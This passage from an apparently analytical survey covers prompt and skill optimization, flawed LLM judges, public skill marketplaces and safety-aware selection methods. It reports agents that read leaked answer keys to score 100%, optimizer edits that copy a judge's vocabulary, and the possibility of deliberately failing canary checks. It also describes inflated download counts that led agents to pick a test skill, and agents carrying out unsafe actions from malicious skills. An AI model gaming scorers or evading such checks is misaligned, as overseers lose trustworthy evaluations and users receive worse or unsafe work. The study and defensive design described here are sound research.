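The skill was the same in both kinds of run, so the leak doesn't show that a cheating prompt won. But such a leak would ruin a comparison of prompts. If every candidate lets the agent find the answers, they all score 100% and the choice between them is arbitrary. If only some candidates lead the agent to look in the folder, those will win. The fixed checks later rejected three of the Optimizer's edits that told the agent to read files or run commands. Those edits could have led the agent to the answers, though Wahi doesn't report whether they would have raised the score.

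Wahi discovered the cheating through a badly written test case. In its expected answer, the period at the end of a standard preamble was a fatal violation. The cheating runs gave that answer, which no honest analysis would have produced.

### Biased judges and rigid metrics

Some other failures made scores less accurate but had no reported effect on which prompt won. The code judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released its memory and would eventually crash, while the human expert gave it 1. The judge also praised code as "defensive" when it silently discarded every error. In a compliance case, the agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for overlooking a stray semicolon. Another agent gave a valid reason but lost marks for leaving out the expected phrase.

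The test for quotations was too rigid. It divided the number of words that the agent's and reviewer's quotations shared by the number of words in either one, and required at least 0.5. If the reviewer marked 40 words and the agent quoted only the 18 that mattered, the agent would score 18/40, or 0.45, and fail. Choosing prompts by this score would probably favor those that make the agent quote whole clauses.

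The code judge also wrote its rating before its reasons, so the reasons could merely justify a rating it had already given. The table lists Wahi's attempts to improve this judge. An exact match means the judge's rating equals the reference rating.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches, of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the ratings | 24 | 0.69 |
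| 3 | Maximum ratings for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum ratings for a related fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the rating | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting a rubric achieves little and that restricting the form of the output works better. The last change improved both measures, but it added only three exact matches to the starting prompt's total, in a single run. A model also supplied 39 of the reference ratings, so agreeing with them mostly means agreeing with that model.

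An earlier result from the same judge shows overfitting. Its prompt matched 80% of ratings on the 15 directories used for tuning but only 51.9% on all 54. If 12 of the 28 total matches came from those 15, the prompt matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The engineers appear to have rated only those 15, so some of the gap may come from having different raters.

### What the new checks caught

PROCTOR's fixed checks allow at most one new example and usually two changed instructions per edit. They reject text that sends the agent to files, websites or commands, and check that the program can still read the prompt and that its output format hasn't changed. The Teacher can't overrule these checks. The agents now also run in an isolated environment without old results.

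In suites with at least 20 cases, Wahi hides some of the cases from every agent that proposes or grades edits. Wahi also plants impossible cases, called canaries, modeled on the one about the period. Passing one suggests the agent has found the answers, so a perfect score triggers an audit instead of a release.

Wahi counts 13 occasions in about 50 rounds when these safeguards stopped or reversed an edit, though that number overstates what the new checks added.

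- Six were edits that the Teacher had approved and that then lowered the training score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Any optimizer that keeps only its best version would have dropped them.
- Three were the edits that sent the agent to files or commands.
- Two had too many examples, because the Optimizer's own instructions allowed three and the check allowed one.
- One was the placeholder prompt. Elsewhere, Wahi writes that the system promoted this prompt and that only a human audit caught it.
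- One was the impossible case that exposed the answer key.

### What they could still miss

The edit that copied the judge's vocabulary could pass every fixed check, since it might need only one new instruction that doesn't mention files or change the format. The training score would rise because the same judge grades the reruns. The compliance suites are too small to have a hidden partition, which would also miss this kind of edit.

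An edit that deleted the tax rules could pass the same way if it made no more than two changes. Only the Teacher might reject either edit, and Wahi concedes that the Teacher is an LLM judge reading text written to persuade it. The Optimizer also retains the Teacher's objections for up to three attempts, so it may learn to satisfy the Teacher without improving the edit. Wahi lists three failures that have no mechanical remedy, including that the judge confuses trivial faults with serious ones.

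Canaries also have a limit that Wahi acknowledges. An agent that cheats selectively could fail the impossible case on purpose.

The best evidence that a prompt improved on new cases comes from the 100-case suite. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi thinks the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

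### How much one report can establish

The report shows that real scorers contain flaws like these and that an optimizer that exploits them can produce a worse prompt. It can't show how often this happens. It has one author, all the models belong to one family, and the systems are private, so outsiders can't rerun the tests. Wahi also warns against inferring how common each failure is. Wahi's later theory paper treats the vocabulary case as evidence of exploitation, not as a controlled estimate.

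Wahi reports no control run in which edits were kept at random, and such a run would use many tokens. On the 100-case suite, running the tests used about 45 million tokens, while the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000. Wahi also reports no measurements of refusals or other safety behavior.

### Reports from other companies

Dropbox engineers saw some of the same behavior when they used GEPA on a judge that rates search results from 1 to 5. Wang and Meyerzon (2026) report in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* that early prompts copied keywords and even usernames from the training examples, and that some changed the rating scale to 1–3 or 1–4. The engineers forbade both in their instructions to the rewriting model. They also counted any unreadable reply as completely wrong, which would have kept Wahi's placeholder prompt from winning.

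In their main result, rewriting the judge's prompt cut the judge's error against human ratings by 45%, which goes against Wahi's conclusion about rubrics. The optimizer had people's explanations for their ratings, and it started from a prompt written for a different model, so there was probably more to fix. Other evidence is mixed. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of training data, revising a judge's prompt raised its agreement with human reviewers from 0.37 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But *SPLICE* (2026) found that writing several versions of a rubric and keeping the best made the rubric slightly worse on average than the original.

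Dropbox later used judges calibrated on human ratings to optimize the prompt of its live chat assistant. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) reports 26% fewer incomplete answers after launch and replies that were 9.8% shorter. This case is more encouraging than Wahi's, and the shorter replies suggest that the improvement didn't come from padding. But Jumani and Meyerzon don't report a human count of incomplete answers, so the judges' preferences could account for some of the gain.

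The same doubt applies to an experiment at Harvey, a legal AI company. *Harvey Drives Legal Agent Learning Via ‘Harness Engineering’* (Artificial Lawyer, 2026) reports that repeated revision raised an agent's average score on 12 legal tasks from 40.8% to 87.7%. An LLM judge provided both the scores and the feedback for the revisions, and the article mentions no test on other tasks. Wahi's case shows that copying a judge's vocabulary can raise scores this much, but real improvement can too.

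A reliable answer key doesn't prevent overfitting. *Optimizing GEPA for production* (Wang, 2026) reports a test of GEPA at Decagon, which makes customer service agents, on a classifier with known correct answers. Increasing the examples from 50 to 500 made the prompt 75% longer and its performance on held-out cases 2% worse. *Better Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) describes a milder problem at LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. Human reviewers there often find instructions that fit only the optimization tasks. On other tasks, these instructions waste tokens but do no other harm, which looks like hitchhiking.

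These companies chose what to publish, and several sell related products, so we can't get the missing failure rates from their reports either. In *Admitted Is Not Effective*, a controlled study outside production, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2026) tested part of Wahi's approach. They had an LLM propose new rules for a coding agent. To be admitted, a rule had to pass fixed checks and then an LLM judge, neither of which measured whether the rule worked.

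The gate admitted 55 of 89 proposals and rejected eight for citing review comments that didn't exist. On held-out tasks, the agent solved 62 of 240 with the original rules and 56 with the final ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The reviews contained few comments to learn from, which may be part of why the rules didn't help. Still, this suggests that checking an edit's text and evidence can keep out unfounded rules without ensuring that the admitted ones are useful. PROCTOR also reruns the tests, but that step depends on the scorer whose flaws the other checks are meant to limit.

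## Observations of public skill collections and leaderboards

A developer who takes a skill from a public site often has no test scores to go by. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) write in *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* that the choice often depends on popularity, ranking, the author's reputation or the skill's own description. They infer this from how the sites present skills, without surveying users. If they are right, developers are in effect using the number a site sorts its listings by as a score, even though it doesn't measure how well a skill performs.

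### How a large directory ranks skills

Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* listed 1,522,971 skills in September 2026, ranked by number of installs. The counts come from Vercel's own installation tool, which reports anonymously when users opt in. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, the site removes duplicate reports every hour and excludes any skill that fails every partner's security audit. Claude also reviews each skill, and the site hides suspicious ones from the rankings. Security checks can therefore remove a skill from the list but can't raise its rank, and benchmark scores don't affect the order.

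Two publishers held 39 of the top 50 places. Feishu, an office software suite, had 26 and the developer Matt Pocock had 13. The Feishu skills in places 14 to 36 had almost the same number of installs, about 722,000 on average. The installation command takes the name of a repository, which can contain many skills, so people probably install the Feishu skills as a set. A skill that nobody wanted would then rank about as high as the ones people came for, which is hitchhiking between files instead of within one.

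A skill can also rank highly because of who published it. In *Show HN*, a discussion thread from January 2026, one of the directory's developers said that Vercel's skills are popular because the company launched the installation tool together with one of them. Other authors were inflating their install counts within days of the launch, according to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*. The company now has an AI agent look for suspicious patterns, such as installs that arrive evenly through the day and night, and a person confirms each finding.

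ClawHub, the public skill collection for the agent OpenClaw, ranks skills with more downloads higher in search results. *Hijacking trust*, from the security company Silverfort, describes a flaw, fixed in March 2026, that let anyone inflate download counts. Silverfort's researchers used it to move a test skill to first place in its category, and users' agents ran the skill about 3,900 times in six days. When the researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendars, it chose the test skill because that skill had the highest score, which partly depends on downloads. This comes close to an experiment on ranking, because the researchers changed the count and not the skill. They had no identical skill with an uninflated count for comparison, but a new skill from an unknown author would normally attract few users.

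Copying a published system message leaves no install record, so it is much harder to find out how often developers do it. The marketplace studies count only skills.

### Where scores do appear

Some sites publish ratings, but most are based on the skill's file rather than its results on tasks. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu et al., 2026) compares four marketplaces. SkillHub rates security, usefulness, output quality, clarity, maintainability and innovation. SkillNet rates five qualities, including safety and whether an agent can run the skill. ClawHub publishes security checks, and SkillsMP publishes no ratings. SkillHub's scores cluster near the top of the scale, so they do little to distinguish good skills from mediocre ones.

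SkillTester, Wang and colleagues' tool, does run tasks. It compares an agent with and without the skill and averages the following points over the tasks.

| Result on a task | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't open the skill, or fails with it | 0 |
| The agent succeeds with the skill and fails without it | 100 |
| The agent succeeds both ways | At least 20, and more if the skill saves time or tokens |

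A skill that changes nothing can therefore still earn points on tasks the agent could already do, as long as the agent opens the skill. SkillTester publishes a separate security score, which is the average pass rate on three groups of tests covering unsafe behavior, permissions and sensitive data. Like SkillAudit, it lets developers choose skills for safety, but they can also sort by usefulness and ignore the security score.

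### What the collections contain

Cao and colleagues searched the four marketplaces in June 2026 with 110 software engineering keywords. They collected 775,790 results, but only 25,139 skills remained after they removed duplicates. They then kept the 13,564 skills that both keyword rules and GPT-5.5 classified as software engineering. Of these, 2,067 were no longer in their repositories, so the final collection has 11,497.

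About 64% of these skills contain only instructions, and just under 14% include code that an agent can run. The average SKILL.md is 2,078 tokens long. Two thirds of the skills cover writing, reviewing or testing code. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the standard procedures and clear feedback in that kind of work. The same features make these tasks easy to benchmark, so skills for them are the easiest to choose by score.

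Cao and colleagues also collected the security results that ClawHub publishes for its skills. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner for skills, flagged the same 19.6% of them. VirusTotal alone flagged another 11.4%, and SkillSpector alone another 17.3%. A user who rejected every flagged skill would lose nearly half the collection. On SkillNet, by contrast, no skill received the lowest safety rating. The two sites hold mostly different skills, but a gap this wide is probably due more to differences between the raters. *Context Matters* (2026) likewise notes that scanners' high flag rates could mean either many malicious skills or many false alarms.

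### How agents behave with risky public skills

A flagged skill does harm only if an agent follows it. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested this with real skills in *OpenSkillRisk*. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who studied loopholes in regulations.) They started with 175,891 English-language skills that two marketplaces offered up to March 20, 2026. A scanner and two LLMs narrowed these to 1,799 candidates, and the researchers checked a sample by hand and kept 263 skills. Of these, 139 are malicious and 124 are dangerous only in some circumstances, such as when the agent does more than the user authorized.

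The researchers wrote a harmless request for each skill that could be completed safely, and ran the agent in an isolated environment with imitation services. An LLM judge decided from the records whether the agent had taken the unsafe action and whether it had warned the user. The table shows 7 of the 15 combinations of agent software and model.

| Agent software | Model | Took the unsafe action | Warned the user |
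|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1% | 78.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 79.9% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 76.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.6% | 72.6% |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 19.8% |

These rates aren't comparable with the unsafe action rates in the experiments that paired harmless skills with harmful requests. They may also understate the rates in ordinary use, because a system message told every agent to put the user's goals above the skill's instructions and to remember that the user might not know of hidden risks.

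Agents took the unsafe action in 22.0% of runs with malicious skills and 35.6% of runs with context-dependent skills. A developer who screens public skills only for malice would therefore miss the context-dependent ones, which led to unsafe actions more often. The rate of unsafe actions was about 50% for skills that expand the agent's authority or take control of its instructions, and 19% for skills that send data out.

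Liu and colleagues also wrote a guard skill that describes these risks. It helped little when agents had to find it themselves. Loading it before every task lowered the unsafe rate by 11 to 21 points in the four systems they tried, but the agents then balked at an average of 22.5% of 40 harmless skills. A developer choosing by score on ordinary tasks might well drop the guard skill for that reason.

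The benchmark includes risky skills because the researchers searched for them. The skills' developers may have written them that way from the start, and *OpenSkillRisk* doesn't relate a skill's danger to its rank.

### Are popular skills safer?

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub as of March 16, 2026. Its LLM-based system looked for malicious patterns, differences between what a skill claims and what it does, and dangerous combinations with other skills. It gave 9.9% a clean result, approved 59.8% with minor findings and marked 30.4% as needing review. Guo and colleagues conclude that over 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit, but that figure counts every skill with a minor finding as a failure.

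They then divided the skills by rank into 25 groups of 100. Between about 20% and 35% of the skills in each group needed review. If the true rate were 30% in every group, the standard error would be 4.6 points, so chance alone would produce a range about as wide as the one observed. Within the top 2,500, rank seems to carry almost no information about safety. The study has no unpopular skills to compare with the popular ones.

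The result also depends on which model does the auditing. On the 20 most downloaded skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 55% and GPT-5.2-Codex approved 95%. Nex-N1, which Guo and colleagues used for the large audit, approved 90%, one of the higher rates.

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of popularity. They scanned 6,309 skills in July and August 2026, sampling from three bands of GitHub-style stars on SkillsMP and three bands of downloads on ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which others already examine closely, and those nobody uses. An LLM read every file in each skill, and an agent then ran nearly all the skills in isolation.

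The table gives the percentage of skills with a threat and the percentage with a risk, which were measured separately. A threat is a sign that the author meant harm. Risk is how much damage the skill could do with the access it uses, such as running commands, reading passwords or sending data, whatever the author intended.

| Measure | Site | Least popular band | Middle band | Most popular band |
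|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | SkillsMP | 5.8 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Threat | ClawHub | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Risk | SkillsMP | 35.5 | 38.0 | 42.6 |
| Risk | ClawHub | 62.4 | 68.5 | 69.6 |

Risk rises with popularity on both sites, but threats show no consistent relation to it. Pandey and colleagues explain that widely used skills do more, which raises their measured risk. A skill that only gives writing advice, for example, has little that could be misused. This resembles correlated change, in that usefulness and access increase together. But access does not imply misbehavior, and four in five of the skills at the two highest risk levels showed no sign of bad intent.

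The small differences may not be reliable. One publisher wrote 266 of the skills, so a few authors can shift a percentage. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, 16% got a different verdict, mostly skills that were already close to the threshold. But when they read 140 skills with a clean verdict, they found no missed threats.

### Why a snapshot can't reveal selection

The Price equation can turn the ClawHub figures into a covariance. Suppose each band has the same number of skills, and a skill has 1, 10 or 100 installs depending on its band. The average risk rate per skill is 66.8%, and the average per install is 69.4%, so popularity adds 2.6 points to the risk that users meet. (The install numbers are invented, but any that rise with popularity give a positive result.)

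That difference would be real, but it could have several causes. Users may prefer skills that do more. Well-known publishers may both attract more users and write more ambitious skills. In that case, the same skills from unknown authors would have stayed at the bottom. Popularity can also affect which skills remain listed. If a site removes malicious skills faster once they become popular, the most popular band will look safer even if users are no better at avoiding them. That could explain ClawHub's falling threat rates, and the 2,067 vanished skills in the study by Cao and colleagues show how many skills a later snapshot can miss.

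To detect selection for a trait, researchers would need each skill's text from before it was ranked, a measurement of the trait in that text, and the number of installs afterward. They would also have to include skills that failed or disappeared. Comparing skills by the same publisher would remove much of the effect of reputation. A directory could also show some visitors the skills in random order, which would separate the effect of a skill's position from that of its content.

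Such a study would still be about selection by popularity. To measure the effect of benchmark scores, it would have to compare adoption before and after a site began displaying them, and measure an unscored trait both times. Version histories would help show whether authors rewrite their skills to climb the ranking, but only ClawHub, of the four marketplaces, provides them, and most of its software skills have not changed since their first release.

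### How much private testing raises a leaderboard score

Model leaderboards do use a performance measure, and developers use them to choose between versions. They are mostly choosing among models, not prompts, but the statistics are the same. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, or 43 including the site's image leaderboard. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models there.

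The researchers simulated the gain from testing several variants and publishing the best. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, replied that such numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

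A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for luck alone. On the Elo scale, a model that leads by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its contests, which is 51.6% for an 11-point lead and 57.1% for a 50-point lead. If a model gets n votes against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, and ties are ignored, the standard error of its rating is about 347/√n points. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good variants will appear about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum Arena requires, the luckiest will appear about 25 points too high.

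Variants usually differ in quality, though. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of one Cohere model, both of which had done well in internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The gap is about twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real. Arena considers such gains a benefit, because private testing helps companies find their best model.

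That defense deals with the winner's curse but not with off-target traits. New votes after the release will correct an inflated score, but they won't change which version the company chose. If voters prefer confident answers, the company will have chosen a confident version.

### Llama 4 and the style that voters reward

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen on the leaderboard. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the high-ranking version was customized to appeal to human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that the released version ranked lower because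 it had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

This is good evidence that a company can raise its rank by catering to voters' preferences, and that the resulting model may behave differently from the one it releases to the public. It is weaker evidence about emojis, because Meta both tuned the model and had many variants to choose from, and the two versions may have differed in other ways that voters liked. The public also can't check whether the variants Meta rejected were less expressive.

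Other evidence on style is also indirect. The Decoder quotes a critic who found small models with little knowledge of the world near the top, and a model excellent for everyday use much lower down. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions modeled on the leaderboard's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that an LLM judge grades ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what human voters would prefer, but the model had still learned something specific to one kind of test.

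The usual way to measure a preference for style is to add style terms to the rating model. The chance that answer A beats answer B depends on the difference in the two models' ratings plus γ times the difference in length, and similar terms can cover headings, lists or bold type. If γ is positive, longer answers win more often than the ratings alone would predict. That could be because voters like padding or because the longer answers contained more that was useful. Showing voters some answers in both their original form and a shorter form with the same content would separate the two explanations.

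### Rule changes and system prompts

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to a small number of private variants, such as three at a time, but Arena has done neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* permits companies to test several variants before a release if its system has capacity. Arena gives them the results privately and then removes the unreleased models.

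Arena has changed how it presents results. Under its policy of April 30, 2026, it marks a score as preliminary if the votes came from before the model's release, until it has enough new votes. It removes any model whose public version doesn't stay available for at least 30 days. It also shows the range of ranks each model could hold given the uncertainty in the scores, which would have shown that Singh and colleagues' two identical models were tied.

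The scorer can change too. On its separate leaderboard for agents, Arena used fixed rules to decide whether a failed command was the agent's mistake, but these rules sometimes penalized correct tests and missed hidden errors. Arena replaced the rules with an LLM judge in October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The change probably removes some flaws, but agents may now benefit from looking competent to the judge.

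The April policy also lets the company that submits a model choose its system prompt. A company could therefore test the same model with different prompts as separate private variants and choose a prompt by its score. Whether companies do this is not public. Arena should have the answers and votes for both withdrawn and released variants, so it could compare the two groups for length, flattery or readiness to refuse, which can't be done from the public rankings.

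## Trials of selection methods that also measure safety

If the shoe shop added requests for strangers' addresses to its test, prompt B might no longer win. Several research teams tried versions of this in 2026. Some added a safety score to the search or set a limit on unsafe behavior, and others checked each skill separately.

### Unsafe skills that later tasks reuse

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings file to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. The agent turns the procedure into a skill. In a later session, the user asks only for the standard setup, and the agent follows the skill and sends the file again.

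*Practice Makes Unsafe* tests how often this happens, using 525 tasks in 25 sequences of 21. Each sequence repeats a pattern three times: three malicious tasks, then three related harmless ones. After every three tasks, an evolution method updates the agent's skills. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session that keeps only the skills. The researchers tried five evolution methods on each of four agents and a sixth on one of them, for 21 combinations. All the agents ran on the model MiniMax-M2.7.

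In 15 of the 21 combinations, agents that kept skills succeeded at more of the harmless tasks during learning than agents that kept none. In 17, they completed more of the malicious tasks. Some of these increases are tiny, and one is a single extra task out of 225. Codex completed 65% of the malicious tasks even without skills, and only two of the five methods raised that rate. All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills, and 15 of them led to harm in the new session.

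The agents learned partly from the malicious tasks, so this isn't a test of selection on harmless work alone. Replacing those tasks with harmless ones cut the average rate of harm in the new session from 13.1% to 1.5%. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which harmless skills made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests, because every request in the new session was innocent.

The results also show what would happen if a developer chose an evolution method by its usefulness. The table covers the two agents with the clearest contrast. It gives the percentage of new-session tasks that each agent completed and the percentage in which it did harm, according to an LLM judge.

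| Evolution method | Claude Code: completed | Harm | OpenClaw: completed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| EvoSkill | 61.3 | 28.0 | 42.7 | 30.7 |
| SkillClaw | 28.0 | 0 | 17.3 | 0 |
| AutoSkill | 65.3 | 18.7 | 68.0 | 17.3 |
| SkillsVote | 61.3 | 16.0 | 33.3 | 4.0 |
| SkillOpt | 45.3 | 1.3 | 33.3 | 0 |

AutoSkill scores highest on usefulness with both agents. Its harm rates of 18.7% and 17.3% are above the five-method averages of 12.8% and 10.4%, so choosing by usefulness would lead to more harm than choosing at random would on average. There are only two pools, and both contain the same five methods, so the pattern could easily be specific to AutoSkill. A developer who also looked at harm might prefer SkillOpt on Claude Code, which scores 20 points lower on usefulness but had 1 harmful run out of 75, compared with AutoSkill's 14.

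### SafeEvolve and its usefulness-only control

The same paper proposes SafeEvolve, which adds safety checks to any evolution method at two points. The first is when the method writes a skill. An LLM critic reads the new skill and its history, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1, and marks the unsafe passages. A second LLM may delete those passages or narrow an overly general rule, but it may not add text. The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. This resembles the prompt sanitization that Biddulph and Carroll tried, except that it happens during the search.

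At the second point, when a later task needs a skill, SafeEvolve ranks skills by their estimated usefulness minus their risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve gives a mark to every skill the agent used, and it retires any skill that collects too many marks. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, first tries each shortened skill on a few harmless tasks and quarantines the original if the shortened one has lost too much usefulness.

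The researchers tested both versions on OpenClaw with two evolution methods. They also ran a control with the same machinery and budget, but guided only by usefulness signals. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security tools for OpenClaw.

| Setup | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm in new session | Tasks completed in new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution alone | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness-only control | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
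| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |

SafeEvolve cut the share of harmful runs from 21.3% (32 of 150) to 4.0% (6 of 150), but the usefulness-only control also cut it, to 8.0% (12 of 150). Chance could explain the difference between 12 and 6 harmful runs, but the difference in usefulness is much too large for that. The agent completed 108 tasks with the control and 61 with SafeEvolve.

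So most of the improvement didn't require a measure of safety. A likely reason is that the unsafe steps didn't raise the score and had only been carried along with text that did. Sending a settings file to a stranger does nothing for a user who wants a standard setup, so a process that trims skills and drops the less useful ones may remove such steps even without checking for safety. The paper doesn't test this explanation, which wouldn't apply where the unsafe text raises the score, as B's line about settling every request in a single reply might.

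The safety signals did clearly change how often agents retrieved unsafe skills. This could matter over more than three tasks, because an unsafe skill that stays in use has more chances to do harm.

Much of SafeEvolve's drop in task completion seems to come from retiring skills. Without retirement, the agent completed 60.7% of the new tasks and did harm in 5.3%, so it was as safe as SafeEvolve-UP and completed more tasks. SecureClaw also did slightly better than SafeEvolve-UP on both measures. None of the setups did much to stop agents from completing openly malicious tasks. Agents completed 70.4% of these with evolution alone and 66.0% with SafeEvolve.

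### Prompts written for one aim or for two

Measuring one kind of good behavior can make another kind worse. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them without good reason. It gives the example of a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A model can fail by agreeing that the earth is flat, or by lecturing the user on physics and ignoring the humiliation.

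Their benchmark has 500 scenarios. In each, an LLM plays a user who keeps up the pressure throughout a ten-turn conversation, and another LLM grades sycophancy and emotional support separately. A model fails on support if it ignores or distorts what the user has shared, or overrides the user's choices. The main failure rates come from 390 scenarios designed to test sycophancy and 110 designed to test support.

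The researchers gave eight models a prompt that put accuracy first. All eight then had fewer sycophancy failures, by 24 to 57 percentage points, but more support failures. The increase in support failures was statistically significant for five models, and about half of the new failures were severe. The eight included some of the strongest models available in September 2026, so this side effect isn't limited to small or old models. GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while its support failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

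Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt for both aims. It kept the accuracy rules but asked for proportionate warmth and attention to what users disclose. They tried it on four models. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Prompt | Sycophancy failures | Support failures |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Both aims | 24.9% | 0.9% |

On all four models, the prompt with both aims cut sycophancy by roughly half or more and kept support failures at or below the baseline. But the accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy the most on every model. A developer who scored the three prompts on sycophancy alone would choose the accuracy prompt for all four models, and would probably consider it a clear improvement.

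The researchers wrote these prompts by hand, and no search program chose among them. They also tuned the last one against the same grading rules they later used to test it, so its results may not carry over to other conversations. The accuracy prompt's side effect is better established, because a different accuracy prompt of three sentences also raised support failures for three of four models on a subset of 200 scenarios. A version that explicitly allowed warmth still raised them for two.

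Even when both traits are measured, the best prompt depends on how bad a developer considers each kind of failure. Switching Gemini 3.8 Flash from the prompt with both aims to the accuracy prompt removes 17.5 sycophancy failures per hundred conversations but adds 40.9 support failures. The accuracy prompt is better only for a developer who considers a sycophancy failure more than 2.3 times as bad as a support failure.

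### Combining a task score with a safety score

A prompt optimizer needs a rule for such choices. In the earlier shoe shop example, prompt A passes 77.5% of ordinary messages and grants 10% of requests for a stranger's address. Prompt B passes 87.5% and grants 40%, while prompt C passes 82.5% and grants 10%.

One way to combine task performance and security is a weighted sum, which *Survival of the Safest* (2024) used in an early prompt search that scored both. Suppose the shop subtracts w points for each point of address requests granted. C grants 30 points fewer than B and passes only 5 points fewer, so C beats B if w exceeds 1/6. With a smaller w, B still wins even though the score includes safety.

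The optimizer can instead keep the Pareto set, which is every prompt that no other prompt beats on one measure while at least matching it on the rest. A drops out because C passes more messages and is equally safe, but B and C both stay, so someone still has to choose between them. *MAGE* (2026) keeps such a set for accuracy, prompt length and safety. With three candidates per round, accuracy varied too little for the comparison to be useful, but five candidates were enough.

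A developer can also set a limit and, among the prompts that meet it, choose the one with the best task score. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) calls this the best feasible prompt. If the shop allows at most 10% of address requests to be granted, it ships C. If it allows at most 5%, no candidate qualifies and the search has to continue.

Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, built limits into the search itself. (They are not the Dong and colleagues who studied harmful skills.) Their program ranks prompts by

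J(p) = R(p) − Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ(p) − τᵢ),

where R is the task score, Cᵢ is the rate of some unwanted behavior, τᵢ is its limit and λᵢ is its current weight. After each round, the program raises the weight of any limit that the leading prompts exceed and lowers the weight of any limit that they meet with room to spare. If the shop's limit is 10%, B exceeds it by 30 points, so the weight rises until it passes 1/6 and C overtakes B. The rewriting model also sees the weights, so they affect what it writes as well as which prompts survive.

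### Trade-offs that optimizers measured

One CAPO experiment used school mathematics (GSM8K) as the task and set limits on unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, overlong replies and errors in counting characters. The table leaves out the last two measures. The other optimizers also received all the measurements. APO and GEPA added them with equal weights, and MOPO used a Pareto ranking.

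| Prompt | Mathematics | Unsafe answers (limit 5%) | Harmless requests refused (limit 12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 93.0 | 0.8 | 17.2 |
| APO | 88.3 | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| GEPA | 92.2 | 0.8 | 15.6 |
| MOPO | 89.1 | 1.6 | 13.3 |
| CAPO | 89.8 | 0 | 7.8 |
| CAPO, broader choice of parents | 92.2 | 3.1 | 10.2 |

Only the two CAPO prompts met every limit. The other methods met the safety limit but missed the limit on refusals of harmless requests, some narrowly. The percentages are consistent with tests of 128 items, which would mean that APO missed the refusal limit by one request.

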